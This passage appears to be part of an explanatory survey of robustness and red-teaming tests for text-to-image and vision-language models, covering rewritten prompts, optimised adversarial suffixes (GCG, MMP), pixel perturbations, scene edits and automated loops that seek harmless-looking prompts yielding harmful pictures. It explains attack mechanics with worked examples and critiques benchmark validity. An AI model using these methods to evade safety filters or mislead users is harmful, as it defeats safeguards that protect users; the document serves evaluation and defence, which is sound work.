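On the full set of rewritten prompts, before filtering for hard ones, OpenDalle's average score fell from 46.63 to 30.98 with Shakespearean prompts and to 38.42 with rare phrasing. Its accuracy on spatial relations fell from 34.0% to 9.4% and 14.8%, respectively. Some of that loss must come from rewrites that no longer describe the right arrangement, but the published results do not show how much.

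The results for colours and sizes are easier to interpret. Rare phrasing reduced OpenDalle's accuracy on these prompts only from 31.6% to 28.8%, while Shakespearean phrasing reduced it to 10.0%. Kandinsky, another open model, did slightly better with rare phrasing than with the original prompts (27.8% against 26.4%) and much worse with Shakespearean prompts (14.6%). Unusual vocabulary alone therefore seems to do little harm in this task. The extra scenery in the Shakespearean prompts may be a bigger problem. One example turns "a blue cat and a orange chair" into a cat lying against a chair under a wide sky.

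A rewritten prompt has kept the original's information if a person who has never seen the original can recover it. To test this, the benchmark maker can show people only the rewritten prompt, ask them to list the objects, numbers, colours and positions, and discard the item if their list differs from the original prompt. This takes about a minute per prompt, which is practical for a final set of 200.

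### Suffix optimisation

An algorithm can also leave the original prompt unchanged and add a few words at the end. For example, if the prompt is "a photo of a cup" and the target is a bird, the algorithm searches for a suffix that makes the model draw a bird instead of a cup. This targeted attack is harder than the untargeted one with typos because only one kind of wrong picture counts as a success.

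Generating pictures for every possible suffix would take far too long, so the search uses embeddings. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called MMP, short for multi-modal priors, with the objective

$$\max_{a}\; \cos(v, v_{\text{image}}) + \lambda \cos(v, v_{\text{text}}), \qquad v = F(s \oplus a)$$

where $s$ is the source prompt, $a$ the suffix, $s \oplus a$ the two joined together and $F$ the text encoder. The vector $v_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of the target prompt, "a photo of a bird", and $v_{\text{image}}$ is the embedding of a picture of a bird. In words, the algorithm looks for the suffix that brings the whole prompt closest to both the phrase and the picture, and $\lambda$ sets how much the phrase counts. The search needs only CLIP's two encoders and never runs the part of the model that draws.

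The picture is included because similarity between texts can be misleading. Yang and colleagues put the words "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" into 100 sentence templates and compared the 400 prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The text embeddings of prompts about different subjects were mixed together, and prompts from the same template could be close to each other even when they named different subjects, but the embeddings of the generated pictures formed groups by subject. A suffix might therefore bring a prompt's text embedding close to that of "a photo of a bird" without making the model produce a bird.

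In MMDT, Xu and colleagues use both similarities for MMP and for an adapted version of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), originally an attack on language models. The surrogate generates the target image itself, and they use only source-target pairs where it can already generate both.

#### Why words make gradients awkward

An algorithm can alter an image by following the gradient, because a slightly altered pixel is still a pixel. Prompts are harder to alter this way, because a slightly altered embedding of a word such as "table" usually doesn't correspond to any word that a person could type. Trying every combination of real words is also impractical. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible suffixes of five tokens.

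#### How GCG proposes and tests swaps

GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. It represents the token at each position as a list of 50,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the current token. The gradient with respect to that list gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the score would change if that token took the position. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the procedure to Stable Diffusion. Each round has four steps:

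1. Compute the estimates for every position in the suffix.
2. Keep the $k$ most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make $B$ new prompts, each with one random swap from the shortlist.
4. Run the text encoder on all of them and keep the prompt with the highest actual score.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The prompt is "a photo of a cup" plus a two-word suffix, and $\lambda$ is 1. The current similarities are 0.62 to the target phrase and 0.18 to the target picture, so the score is 0.80. With $k = 2$, the shortlist has four swaps, and the algorithm tests them all.

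| Swap | Estimated score | Similarity to phrase | Similarity to picture | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "feather" in position 1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| "perch" in position 1 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| "nest" in position 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| "morning" in position 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The gradient estimate was highest for "feather", but "perch" has the highest actual score, so GCG keeps "perch" and starts the next round from 0.93. The estimate for "morning" had the wrong sign. Such errors are common because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a word is a large change. GCG therefore tests its candidates before accepting one.

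Shahgir and colleagues ran 100 rounds with $k = 5$ and $B = 512$. They also tried a variant that swaps several tokens at once, which succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attacks, compared with 24.4% for single swaps. They attribute the gain to CLIP's weak sense of word order, but it may instead have come from testing more distinct prompts. A five-token suffix with five candidates per position allows only 25 different single swaps, so most of the 512 test prompts in the single-swap version would have been duplicates.

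#### How MMP uses straight-through estimation

MMP keeps a movable point $Z$ for each position in the suffix. In every round it finds the word nearest to $Z$, runs the text encoder with that word and computes the gradient. It then applies the gradient to $Z$, as though $Z$ itself had gone into the encoder. This shortcut is known as straight-through estimation, and a common way to write it is

$$\hat{Z} = Z + \text{sg}(\text{Proj}(Z) - Z)$$

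where $\text{Proj}(Z)$ is the embedding of the nearest word and $\text{sg}$ marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. When the encoder runs, the two $Z$s cancel and $\hat{Z}$ is a real word. When the algorithm computes the gradient, the bracket drops out and only the first $Z$ remains.

For example, let "stone" have the embedding (1, 0) and "leaf" (0.8, 0.6), and let $Z$ start at (1, 0). Suppose the gradient moves $Z$ by (−0.1, 0.2) in each round. After one round, $Z$ is (0.9, 0.2), which is still closest to "stone", so the prompt has not changed. After two rounds, $Z$ is (0.8, 0.4), which is closer to "leaf", so "leaf" replaces "stone" in the prompt. Small moves in the same direction add up until they replace a word. MMP records the best suffix it has found and returns it at the end.

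Yang and colleagues allowed only whole English words and removed the target's 20 closest synonyms from the vocabulary. With four-token suffixes, they report success rates above 81.8% on two open models.

### How often the attacks succeed

Xu and colleagues give the following success rates (%) on the models that they attacked directly. The typo attack covers only objects.

| Task and attack | Stable Diffusion v2 | OpenDalle | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
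|---|---|---|---|
| Object, typo | 51.17 | 50.00 | 30.83 |
| Object, GCG | 78.00 | 72.50 | 74.00 |
| Object, MMP | 52.00 | 30.00 | 34.00 |
| Attribute, GCG | 64.17 | 11.67 | 19.50 |
| Attribute, MMP | 15.50 | 10.50 | 14.17 |
| Spatial, GCG | 91.26 | 82.69 | 84.72 |
| Spatial, MMP | 66.99 | 77.10 | 75.00 |

GCG beats MMP in all nine comparisons, probably because it tests many real prompts in each round while MMP tests one. However, MMP's prompts were usually more effective on models that neither method had attacked. Typos have success rates competitive with MMP's under an easier test, since any wrong picture counts as a success for a typo, while MMP has to make the model produce a particular object.

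The spatial success rates are the highest but the least convincing, because text-to-image models of this period often got positions wrong without any attack, and each run starts from fresh noise. A model may put the dog to the left of the bench in one picture and to the right in the next, and this would be counted as a successful attack. The table of success rates lacks two controls that would show how much the optimisation contributes: new pictures from the unaltered prompt, and pictures from the prompt with an equally long suffix of random words.

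The rates also depend on which objects are swapped and in which direction. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Shahgir and colleagues failed in all ten attempts to turn a swan on a lake into a horse, but succeeded in nine out of ten attempts at the reverse. Swapping a man and a woman in a library worked in 70% of attempts one way and 50% the other, and swapping a dragon and a knight never worked. Across their pairs, some conditions gave a success probability of 60% and others less than 5%. MMDT's object prompts use 11 categories, so a few easy directions could raise its average considerably.

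The papers also define success differently. Shahgir and colleagues count a suffix as successful only if most of the pictures generated with it match the target text. This helps explain why their success rate for GCG's single swaps is 24.4%, while MMDT's rate for objects is above 70%. The difference is not evidence that the models changed.

### Would a user ever type such a suffix?

One objection to optimised suffixes is that no user writes them. A person who wants a picture of a cup has no reason to add a string of odd words that an algorithm selected to remove the cup from the image. Nobody has a clear reason to use the attack on harmless objects, unless they can add text to someone else's prompt without the user noticing.

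A second objection is that an image containing the target may be a correct response to the altered prompt. Yang and colleagues found that their suffixes often contain words related to the target, and call them "cheating suffixes" for that reason. One of the suffixes that Shahgir and colleagues used to replace a backpack with a cabin contains the word "cottages". A reader of that prompt might reasonably expect a small house in the picture, so the model has made a mistake only if it leaves out the backpack. MMDT's main measure for objects sensibly checks whether the requested object is present, but a rule that counts every appearance of the target as a failure would penalize models for following the whole prompt.

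Yang and colleagues point out that just adding the target's name does not work, so the suffixes' effect still needs explaining. A prompt that names a cup and a bird should produce both, so a suffix that removes the cup reveals a weakness in how the encoder combines words. That weakness might also affect ordinary prompts. Stable Diffusion users often end their prompts with long lists of style words and half-related terms, which resemble the optimised suffixes more than ordinary sentences do. Researchers could easily test whether these lists ever remove an object by adding real ones to MMDT's source prompts and counting the images with an object missing. Until someone does, robust accuracy measured with optimised suffixes is evidence about text encoders but a poor estimate of how often users get the wrong picture.

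### Searching for failures that people can read

Two systems from 2023 look for failures in ordinary language, and their results are easier to connect to what users do. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, built SAGE, which writes a prompt one word at a time. It starts with "A photo of a cat" and asks a language model for words that could come next. It then optimises an embedding for the next word to maximise

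$$-D(G(z, \tau)) + \lambda\, S(\tau_x, \tau_c)$$

where $G$ is the image model, $z$ its starting noise, $\tau$ the prompt's embeddings and $D$ the confidence of several classifiers that the picture contains a cat. The term $S$ is the cosine similarity between the optimised embedding $\tau_x$ and the nearest proposed word $\tau_c$. The first term pushes towards pictures without a cat, and the second keeps the search near words that make sense in the sentence. SAGE adds the closest proposed word to the prompt and repeats the process up to ten times. It also looks one word ahead, because a word that does no damage itself may make the next one more effective.

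Unlike GCG and MMP, SAGE has to generate pictures during the search. This takes more computation, but it tests for the failure directly instead of using a similarity that is supposed to predict it. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues found an artificial token embedding that made a model draw a car when the prompt asked for a cat. The altered prompt's CLIP similarity was still higher to the cat prompt (0.742) than to the car prompt (0.546), so a search for similarity to the target would have missed it.

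SAGE's search may fool the classifiers instead of the image model. When Liu and colleagues used their first set of classifiers, people confirmed only 32.5% of the apparent failures. Adding a classifier that uses only the outlines of objects raised the figure to 77.5%, in a test with 40 repetitions.

SAGE's prompt search succeeded in 59.8% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, as judged by humans, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search with the same language model. The threshold for success was low (more than 10% of a prompt's pictures had to be wrong), but the successful prompts produced wrong pictures 67.5% of the time on average. The search also found failures that few people would have thought to test. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. When the prompt described a cat "tracking" a bear, 96% of the pictures had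 no cat.

A readable prompt can still be ambiguous. "Fighting fish" are a real kind of fish, so a model that draws only a fish may have interpreted "cat fighting fish" as the name of a species. The tracking example is a much better test item because it doesn't have this ambiguity.

MultiMon, built by Tong and colleagues, searches a collection of captions rather than optimising a prompt. It looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder embeds almost identically but a second, text-only encoder does not, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". An image model given such similar embeddings will tend to generate the same table for both sentences, so at least one picture will be wrong. MultiMon gives 150 of these pairs to a language model, which describes the patterns behind them and writes new pairs for each pattern.

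GPT-4 named 14 patterns, including negation, quantities and spatial relations. To check that it was not just repeating what it had read about CLIP, Tong and colleagues tried language models without the pairs, and these came up with only two of the 14. The researchers then generated pictures with Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, against about 20% of pairs from a version that started with random captions. The two annotators did not know which pairs came from which version. Since one wrong picture is enough for a pair to fail, the error rate per picture is between 40% and 80%.

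A pattern of failures is more useful for a benchmark than a single failure, because it identifies what is wrong and can be used to generate new items once models have learned the old ones. Each pair also provides a comparison, since its two prompts usually differ in only a word or two. But prompts with different meanings do not always need different pictures. One photograph can correctly show both "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion", and Tong and colleagues use that pair to test a video model instead.

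## Changing the image given to a vision-language model

Images are easier to search than prompts because an algorithm can follow the gradient directly. Testers also make visible changes, such as blurring a photograph, repainting it, removing an object or writing a word across it. These changes need less computation but are more likely to change the correct answer.

### Small changes to the pixels

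For small pixel changes, MMDT uses AttackVLM, a method that Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Suppose a tester has a photograph of an apple and wants a model to describe it as a ball. The tester takes a picture of a ball, or has a text-to-image model draw one, and solves

$$\max_{x'}\; f(x')^{\top} f(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

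where $x$ is the apple photograph, $x'$ the altered version, $t$ the picture of the ball and $f$ the surrogate's image encoder. The quantity to maximise is the inner product of the two embeddings, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues set this bound at 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. That sounds strict, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and the search can change all of them.

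The search method is projected gradient descent (strictly an ascent here, since the aim is a maximum). In its usual form, each round has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the current picture and compute the inner product with the target's embedding.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would help.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the helpful direction.
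4. Bring back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. This is the projection.

In this example, an invented encoder turns four grey pixels into an embedding with two entries, the first pixel minus the second and the third minus the fourth. The apple picture is (110, 100, 100, 100), so its embedding is (10, 0). The ball's embedding is (−3, 4). The ball's first entry is negative, so the first pixel should go down and the second up. Its second entry is positive, so the third pixel should go up and the fourth down. The bound is 8 and the step size is 4.

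| | Pixels | Embedding | Inner product with the ball | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110, 100, 100, 100 | (10, 0) | −30 | −0.60 |
| After round 1 | 106, 104, 104, 96 | (2, 8) | 26 | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 102, 108, 108, 92 | (−6, 16) | 82 | 0.96 |

A third round would move every pixel 12 levels from its original value, so the projection brings each one back to 8 levels away and the picture stops changing. Its embedding now points in nearly the same direction as the ball's. With a real encoder, the helpful direction for each pixel shifts as the picture changes, so the search has to recompute the gradient every round. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 rounds, which took less than a second per picture.

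They also tried matching the embedding of a target sentence instead of a target picture. In one version of CLIP, unrelated photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to the sentence, and pictures generated from the sentence had 0.313. Photographs altered to match those pictures reached 0.302, while photographs altered to match the sentence reached 0.570. Because 0.570 is so far above the score for pictures that depict the sentence, it suggests that the search exploited a peculiarity of the encoder. The photographs altered to match the sentence were also less effective against other models.

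A photograph of an apple altered this way should still count as a photograph of an apple, unless the changes themselves form a faint drawing of a ball. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by magnifying the changes tenfold and running a captioning model on them, and found nothing related to the target. They also tried bounds on the changes from 2 to 64. Larger bounds visibly damaged the picture and added little to the effect.

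Other attacks have different objectives. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, describes two that researchers used on Google's Bard chatbot. One moves the picture's embedding away from its original position without aiming at a target. The other raises the probability that a surrogate model will write a particular sentence. *AdPO* (2025) also tested attacks aimed at exact outputs, using 10,000 iterations per attack to try to make LLaVA 1.5 produce five fixed statements, with 20 pictures for each. Every attack succeeded. Image encoders trained to withstand such changes resisted to varying degrees.

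#### Success rates on MMDT's surrogates

Xu and colleagues had text-to-image models draw ten kinds of object, paired the kinds as sources and targets, and attacked three open vision-language models. They built the attribute and spatial sets in a similar way. The success rates (%) were:

| Task | LLaVA (Mistral) | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL | Images in MMDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.56 | 86.44 | 50.44 | 1,064 |
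| Attribute | 60.33 | 94.33 | 47.67 | 607 |
| Spatial | 19.00 | 28.96 | 14.71 | 277 |

These percentages are consistent with 450 attempts per model for objects, 300 for attributes and 442 for spatial relations, and the resulting successes add up exactly to the image counts in the last column. MMDT therefore seems to include every successful image, without balancing the number from each surrogate. LLaVA contributed 448 of the object images and Qwen-VL only 227, so LLaVA, the easiest model to fool, has the most influence on the object set.

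The spatial rates are no higher than guessing could produce, since a model that picked one of the question's four positions at random would name the attacker's choice about 25% of the time without any attack. InstructBLIP, which has the highest rate, was probably close to guessing, because it answered only 20.3% of the spatial questions about ordinary COCO photographs correctly. The attack may also have had little difference between embeddings to exploit, because a picture of a bird to the left of a vase contains the same things as one of a bird to the right.

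MMDT's object rates are much more convincing, but they depend on a single question, "What is in this image?" In an example from *Replace-then-Perturb* (2024), a model identified an altered apple as a baseball, then gave unnatural answers to follow-up questions. The attack shifts the embedding of the whole picture, so it probably disturbs the surroundings as well as the apple. A few follow-up questions would have shown whether a model consistently mistakes one object for another or can no longer make sense of the scene.

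Newer research still uses the basic method of matching embeddings. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used it to change the output of several open models.

### Blur, noise and artistic styles

The next kind of test alters the whole picture in ways chosen without querying a model. Xu and colleagues used three corruptions at medium severity. Zoom blur averages copies of the photograph at slightly different magnifications, Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and pixelation reduces the photograph to coarse blocks. They also used an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to redo each photograph in the style of Van Gogh, an oil painting or a watercolour.

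The following accuracies (%) are averages over object recognition, counting, spatial relations and attributes, before Xu and colleagues selected the hardest items.

| Version of the photograph | LLaVA (Mistral) | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| Zoom blur | 40.5 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.6 | 42.8 | 29.3 |
| Pixelation | 43.1 | 40.3 | 28.6 |
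| Van Gogh | 42.1 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Oil painting | 43.0 | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Watercolour | 45.8 | 44.8 | 29.8 |

Most of these losses are small. If each task had 400 questions, which is consistent with the scores, LLaVA's loss on watercolours comes to three questions out of 1,600. Zoom blur lowered all three models' scores the most, and Qwen-VL lost more than the other two on every version. The counting task can't show much about the effect of these changes, because the models counted correctly in only 4.75% to 10.25% of cases even with the original photographs.

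Blur can also make a question unanswerable. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4V sometimes declined to answer questions about badly distorted pictures and scored 0% on counting in the zoom-blurred part of the final set. If a person couldn't count the objects either, declining was the right response and the question is faulty.

A less obvious problem with the artistic styles is that the editing model may change the very detail being tested. Van Gogh's style involves strong blues and yellows, so a white wall in the photograph might become blue in the painting, while the answer key would still list "white". Repainting an image changes its colours much more than the positions of objects, and the scores are consistent with this. On the Van Gogh versions, LLaVA's accuracy on attributes dropped from 55.25% to 44.75% and Qwen-VL's from 58.00% to 48.25%, while LLaVA's accuracy on spatial relations rose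 slightly. As with rewritten prompts, showing people only the altered version can reveal which items to drop.

### Editing the scene

MMDT's simplest scene edit adds red boxes to a photograph. For questions about objects, attributes and actions, Xu and colleagues drew one to three boxes around objects that people had marked in COCO. For counting, they made the number of boxes differ from the correct answer, for example by boxing only two of three cats. For spatial questions, they boxed one of the two objects named in the question and something unrelated.

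They conclude that simple boxes "can easily trigger" hallucinations. On the full pool of photographs, however, the boxes lowered average accuracy only from 51.4% to 50.2% for LLaVA, from 51.4% to 49.9% for Qwen-VL and from 43.6% to 41.8% for InstructBLIP. LLaVA's accuracy on spatial questions rose slightly, from 46.0% to 46.2%. Adding a box leaves the correct answer unchanged in nearly all of these items, because it doesn't move anything in the photograph. Counting questions may be an exception, because people draw boxes to point at things. Someone who boxes two of three cats and asks "How many cats are there?" might mean the boxed ones.

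Removing an object is a stronger test of whether a model relies on which objects usually appear together. For example, a model may report a tennis ball because it has recognised a tennis racket. To test this, Xu and colleagues start with a COCO photograph that contains both. The detector Grounding DINO locates the ball, and a version of Stable Diffusion replaces it with new background (inpainting). The edited picture shows a racket without a ball, so any ball the model reports is made up.

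This procedure can fail in ways that a careless check would miss. The inpainting model has also learned which objects tend to appear together, so it may paint another ball in the gap. The detector may overlook a second ball by the fence. Even a clean removal can leave evidence such as a shadow on the court, from which a vision-language model could reasonably infer that a ball is just out of view.

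Xu and colleagues used DALL·E 3 to generate pictures of objects that seldom appear together. They also made altered versions of famous scenes, such as a Last Supper with eleven people. Some of the models' scores on these pictures may be unreliable. Nova Lite and Nova Pro both got 0% for recognising objects in the rare combinations, while the other eight models got between 43.9% and 73.2%. A technical fault or a blanket refusal is more likely to have caused the zeros than an inability to recognise anything. The scores for famous scenes are mostly multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each task used about seven pictures, so a single answer could change a score by about 14 percentage points.

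The racket photographs also lack an obvious control, the originals with the ball still in them. Without it, a model that always says there is no ball would look reliable. A fair test would ask about both versions and give credit only if the model said yes to the original and no to the edited one.

*AutoHallusion* (2024) automates scene edits. It probes a vision-language model to find which objects the model associates with a given scene, then edits the picture to contradict those associations. It can insert something out of place, insert one of two closely associated objects without the other, or remove an object that usually belongs there. Questions about the edited picture then test whether the model relies on the picture or on its associations. According to the paper, the method often induced hallucinations with both synthetic and real pictures. Probing is a better guide to a model's associations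 than MMDT's caption counts, but the resulting pictures are tailored to the probed model, and another model may have different associations.

### Words that contradict the picture

A vision-language model can read, so words in a picture can compete with the rest of the image. Xu and colleagues put words on backgrounds with a conflicting meaning, such as "rainy" over a sunny day, and asked the model what was written. The question has one correct answer regardless of the background, and a response passed if it contained the word.

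In the final set, GPT-4o passed 70.4% of these items, GPT-4V 43.2% and LLaVA 16.8%. Xu and colleagues infer that the scene influences GPT-4V more easily than GPT-4o. But a model can also fail because it can't read the lettering, and a score on conflicting pictures alone does not separate the two causes. Testing the word "rainy" over actual rain, in the same typeface and position, would separate them. Not every model struggled with the contradiction. Before selection, InstructBLIP read 77.2% of the conflicting words correctly, compared with 36.4% of the misspelt ones.

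The reverse question, "What is the weather like?", would test whether the model answers from the written word instead of the scene. This may matter more in practice, because a shop sign or a slogan on a shirt often has nothing to do with its surroundings. The question also needs more careful wording, since a user could be asking about the caption.

MMDT's safety task also puts part of some requests in the image. A model that learned only from text to refuse harmful requests may not recognise one that arrives partly as image vectors. *Against The Achilles' Heel* reports one explanation, which is that the component connecting vision to language often had no safety training of its own.

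### Searching for confusing pictures instead of making them

A benchmark maker can avoid most of these doubts about validity by searching for unaltered pictures that models confuse. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) does this by applying the idea behind MultiMon to images instead of captions. The search compares pictures from two large public collections using CLIP and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text. It keeps a pair if the cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper calls these pairs "CLIP-blind" because CLIP gives both pictures nearly the same embedding despite clear visual differences.

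The researchers then looked at the pairs and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average. Every model in the study except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that.

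The scoring explains why models did worse than chance. A model that cannot distinguish the two pictures tends to give the same answer for both, and it then gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, and the paper reports that GPT-4V scored more than 50 points lower. This compares people's share of correct questions with the model's share of correct pairs, but the mismatch matters little here. Even if every human mistake fell in a different pair, people would still have got about 91% of the pairs right.

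Using these pairs to show that CLIP causes the failures is somewhat circular. The search selected pairs that one CLIP encoder confuses, and LLaVA 1.5 uses an encoder from the same family, so LLaVA was almost guaranteed to score poorly. The paper gives better evidence in an experiment that mixed DINOv2's image features into those that LLaVA receives. LLaVA then did better on the pairs, although too much DINOv2 made it worse at following instructions.

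They also used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns, including direction, number, position and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type encoders on 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and condition. The best encoder matched 39.3% of all pairs correctly, while one with five times as many parameters matched 33.3%. The score for each pattern is imprecise because a single pair changes it by almost seven percentage points.

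*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the paired design on a larger scale, with 10,000 human-verified items. It uses CLIP and ChatGPT to find and write candidates from existing collections of images and text. Each question comes with two ordinary photographs that require different answers, so a model cannot get both right from the question alone. Without this pairing, a model could guess the likely answer to many questions without using the picture. For example, it could say "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is and usually be right.

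The study tested 55 models. People scored above 90%, and well-known models, including GPT-4o, scored 50 to 70 points lower. Many models tended to choose the same answer for both photographs, a pattern that MMVP's scoring also detects. Both studies describe models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are not reliable estimates for newer models.

### Which tests resemble ordinary use

None of these collections consists of pictures that people have sent to a deployed model, so any comparison with ordinary use is a matter of judgement. Optimised pixel changes resemble ordinary use least, because they occur only when someone wants the model to give a wrong answer. This could still happen wherever one person supplies the picture and another relies on the description. For example, a seller might alter a product photograph for a shop whose model writes the listings. Zhao and colleagues tested only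 digital files fed directly to the models, and they leave pictures taken through a camera to future work. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that larger models also seem harder to mislead in this way, at least with images optimised against other models.

Blur, noise and coarse pixels are much closer to what people upload, since phone cameras shake and old pictures have low resolution. MMDT's versions are artificial, but a team could check them against real blurred photographs. Words are also common in pictures, on signs, packaging and screenshots. Words that contradict the scene are rarer, but an advertisement for a beach holiday on a rainy street is one example. People draw red boxes on screenshots to point something out, so a model should not always ignore them. Photographs repainted in the style of Van Gogh mostly test generalisation, although people do ask about real paintings.

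MMVP and NaturalBench pair ordinary photographs, so their individual items are the most natural of all. Their failure rates are less representative of ordinary photographs, because the makers searched for pictures that models would confuse. A tester who wants a tennis racket without a ball can also use existing photographs of rackets on shop shelves, which avoids the shadows and repainted balls that inpainting can leave.

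## Test cases written by models and by people

Most of the methods so far alter or select existing prompts and pictures. A language model can also write new test cases and revise them based on how the target responds. Human testers work in much the same way, and some recent projects combine the two.

### The generate, test and refine loop

The loop needs a generator, a target model and a judge. In round $t$, the generator writes a case $x_t$, the target produces an output $y_t$, and the judge gives that output a score $s_t$. The generator then uses all three to write the next case:

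$$x_{t+1} = G(x_t, y_t, s_t)$$

The generator is usually a language model, and often another model gives written feedback on the output, which the generator uses to revise its test cases. This loop needs only black-box access. Perez and colleagues' basic generator used a language model to write questions but never revised them.

In the following invented example, the generator looks for prompts that make a text-to-image model draw the wrong number of cups. The target model draws five pictures for each prompt, and the judge is a program that counts the cups.

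| Round | Prompt | Pictures | Marked wrong | Advice for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cups on a table | Two cups in all five | 0 of 5 | Add something that suggests another number |
| 2 | Two cups on a table with six chairs | Six cups in three, two cups in two | 3 of 5 | Add more chairs |
| 3 | Two cups on a table with twelve chairs | Too many cups in four | 4 of 5 | Try a different setting |
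| 4 | Two cups in front of a mirror | Two cups and their reflections in all five | 5 of 5 | Keep the mirror |

Rounds 2 and 3 found a real weakness in the model, which tends to draw a cup for every chair. In round 4 the model drew what the prompt described, but the program acting as judge counted the reflections as extra cups. A loop like this finds whatever its judge counts as a failure, including the judge's own mistakes. This mistake produced the highest score so far, so the generator will now write more prompts with mirrors.

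### Prompts that look safe but lead to unsafe pictures

*ART* (2024), short for automatic red-teaming, describes a system that looks for harmless-looking prompts from which a text-to-image model produces harmful pictures. Ordinary users might get such a picture without wanting one, and filters that read only the prompt do little to prevent this.

ART divides the work between two models. A vision-language model, the Guide, uses the latest prompt and picture to write instructions for improving the prompt. A language model, the Writer, follows them to revise the prompt. The search starts from "a pic of a cat", a category of harm and some keywords, and runs for 50 rounds. Separate detectors check all the prompts and pictures only after the search ends, so the Guide works without their results.

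To train the two models, the researchers needed safe prompts that had produced unsafe pictures. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and generated images, for 81 keywords in seven categories and collected 1,000 prompts per keyword. They kept a prompt only if none of three text detectors flagged it and at least one of three image detectors flagged its picture, which left 15,607 prompts.

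*ART* built two training sets from this collection. The first, used to train the Guide, paired prompts from different categories with instructions from Llama 3 for turning one into the other. The trained Guide then wrote the instructions for the second set, which taught the Writer to follow them. Nobody checked the results by hand, and the paper lists the resulting mismatches among its limitations.

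The tests covered three versions of Stable Diffusion without their safety filters and used 255 prompts in each category. ART succeeded with 56.25% of its prompts on version 1.5, 57.87% on version 2.1 and 63.31% on XL. For comparison, 6.27% of 255 ordinary COCO captions succeeded on version 1.5.

A prompt counted as a success if it passed the text detectors and any of six image detectors flagged at least one of its five pictures, which is a generous definition. Of the 7,815 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector Q16 flagged 1,616 (21%), while Stable Diffusion's own safety filter flagged 189 (2.4%). The next section discusses how far to trust such detectors.

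ART's rates are also weak evidence about the benign users it is meant to protect, because its search aims for a category of harm and benign users do not. The captions are closer to ordinary use, but *ART* attributes their 6.27% rate mainly to oversensitive detectors.

#### Adding the judge's verdict

In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (ICCV 2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues, a different team from MMDT's, present a method that does feed the verdicts back. A single vision-language model receives the prompt, the pictures and the detectors' results, describes how they fall short of the goal, writes instructions for a better prompt and then rewrites the prompt. The team used the same seven-billion-parameter model as ART's Guide and fine-tuned it on more than 6,000 example conversations, although the ART researchers had expected a single model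 to need more parameters and better data for this.

They started from 560 prompts and attacked Stable Diffusion 2.1. With up to three rounds, their method produced a safe prompt that led to an unsafe picture in 76.61% of cases, compared with 50.89% for ART and 28.04% for the unchanged starting prompts.

Much of this advantage comes from repeated attempts. In a version without starting prompts, the success rate was 33.93% before any revision, 51.07% after one round, 78.21% after three and 87.68% after five. A success rate for an iterative method therefore means little without the number of rounds. The method also appears to have used the same detectors to guide the search and score the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting prompts to those detectors. On DALL·E 3, which has its own filters, the method succeeded in about 84% of 140 attempts within three rounds.

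#### A loop that needs no training

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid fine-tuning in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*. Their system, ADVPIE, keeps a list of its most successful prompts, compares the two latest attempts, and makes words from successful prompts more likely to appear in the next prompt.

The list seems to be the most useful part of the feedback. In a test with one category and one model, ADVPIE succeeded 37.67% of the time according to its main judge. The rate was 27.33% without any feedback and 21.83% with all the feedback except the list and its scores. Written advice may make the generator less effective if it has no successful examples to follow.

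ADVPIE's success rate on a version of Flux varied with which of three automatic judges scored the pictures. It was 58.71% with Gemma 3, which had also guided the search, 49.64% with a second judge, and 1.21% with Google's SafeSearch, which covers fewer kinds of harm.

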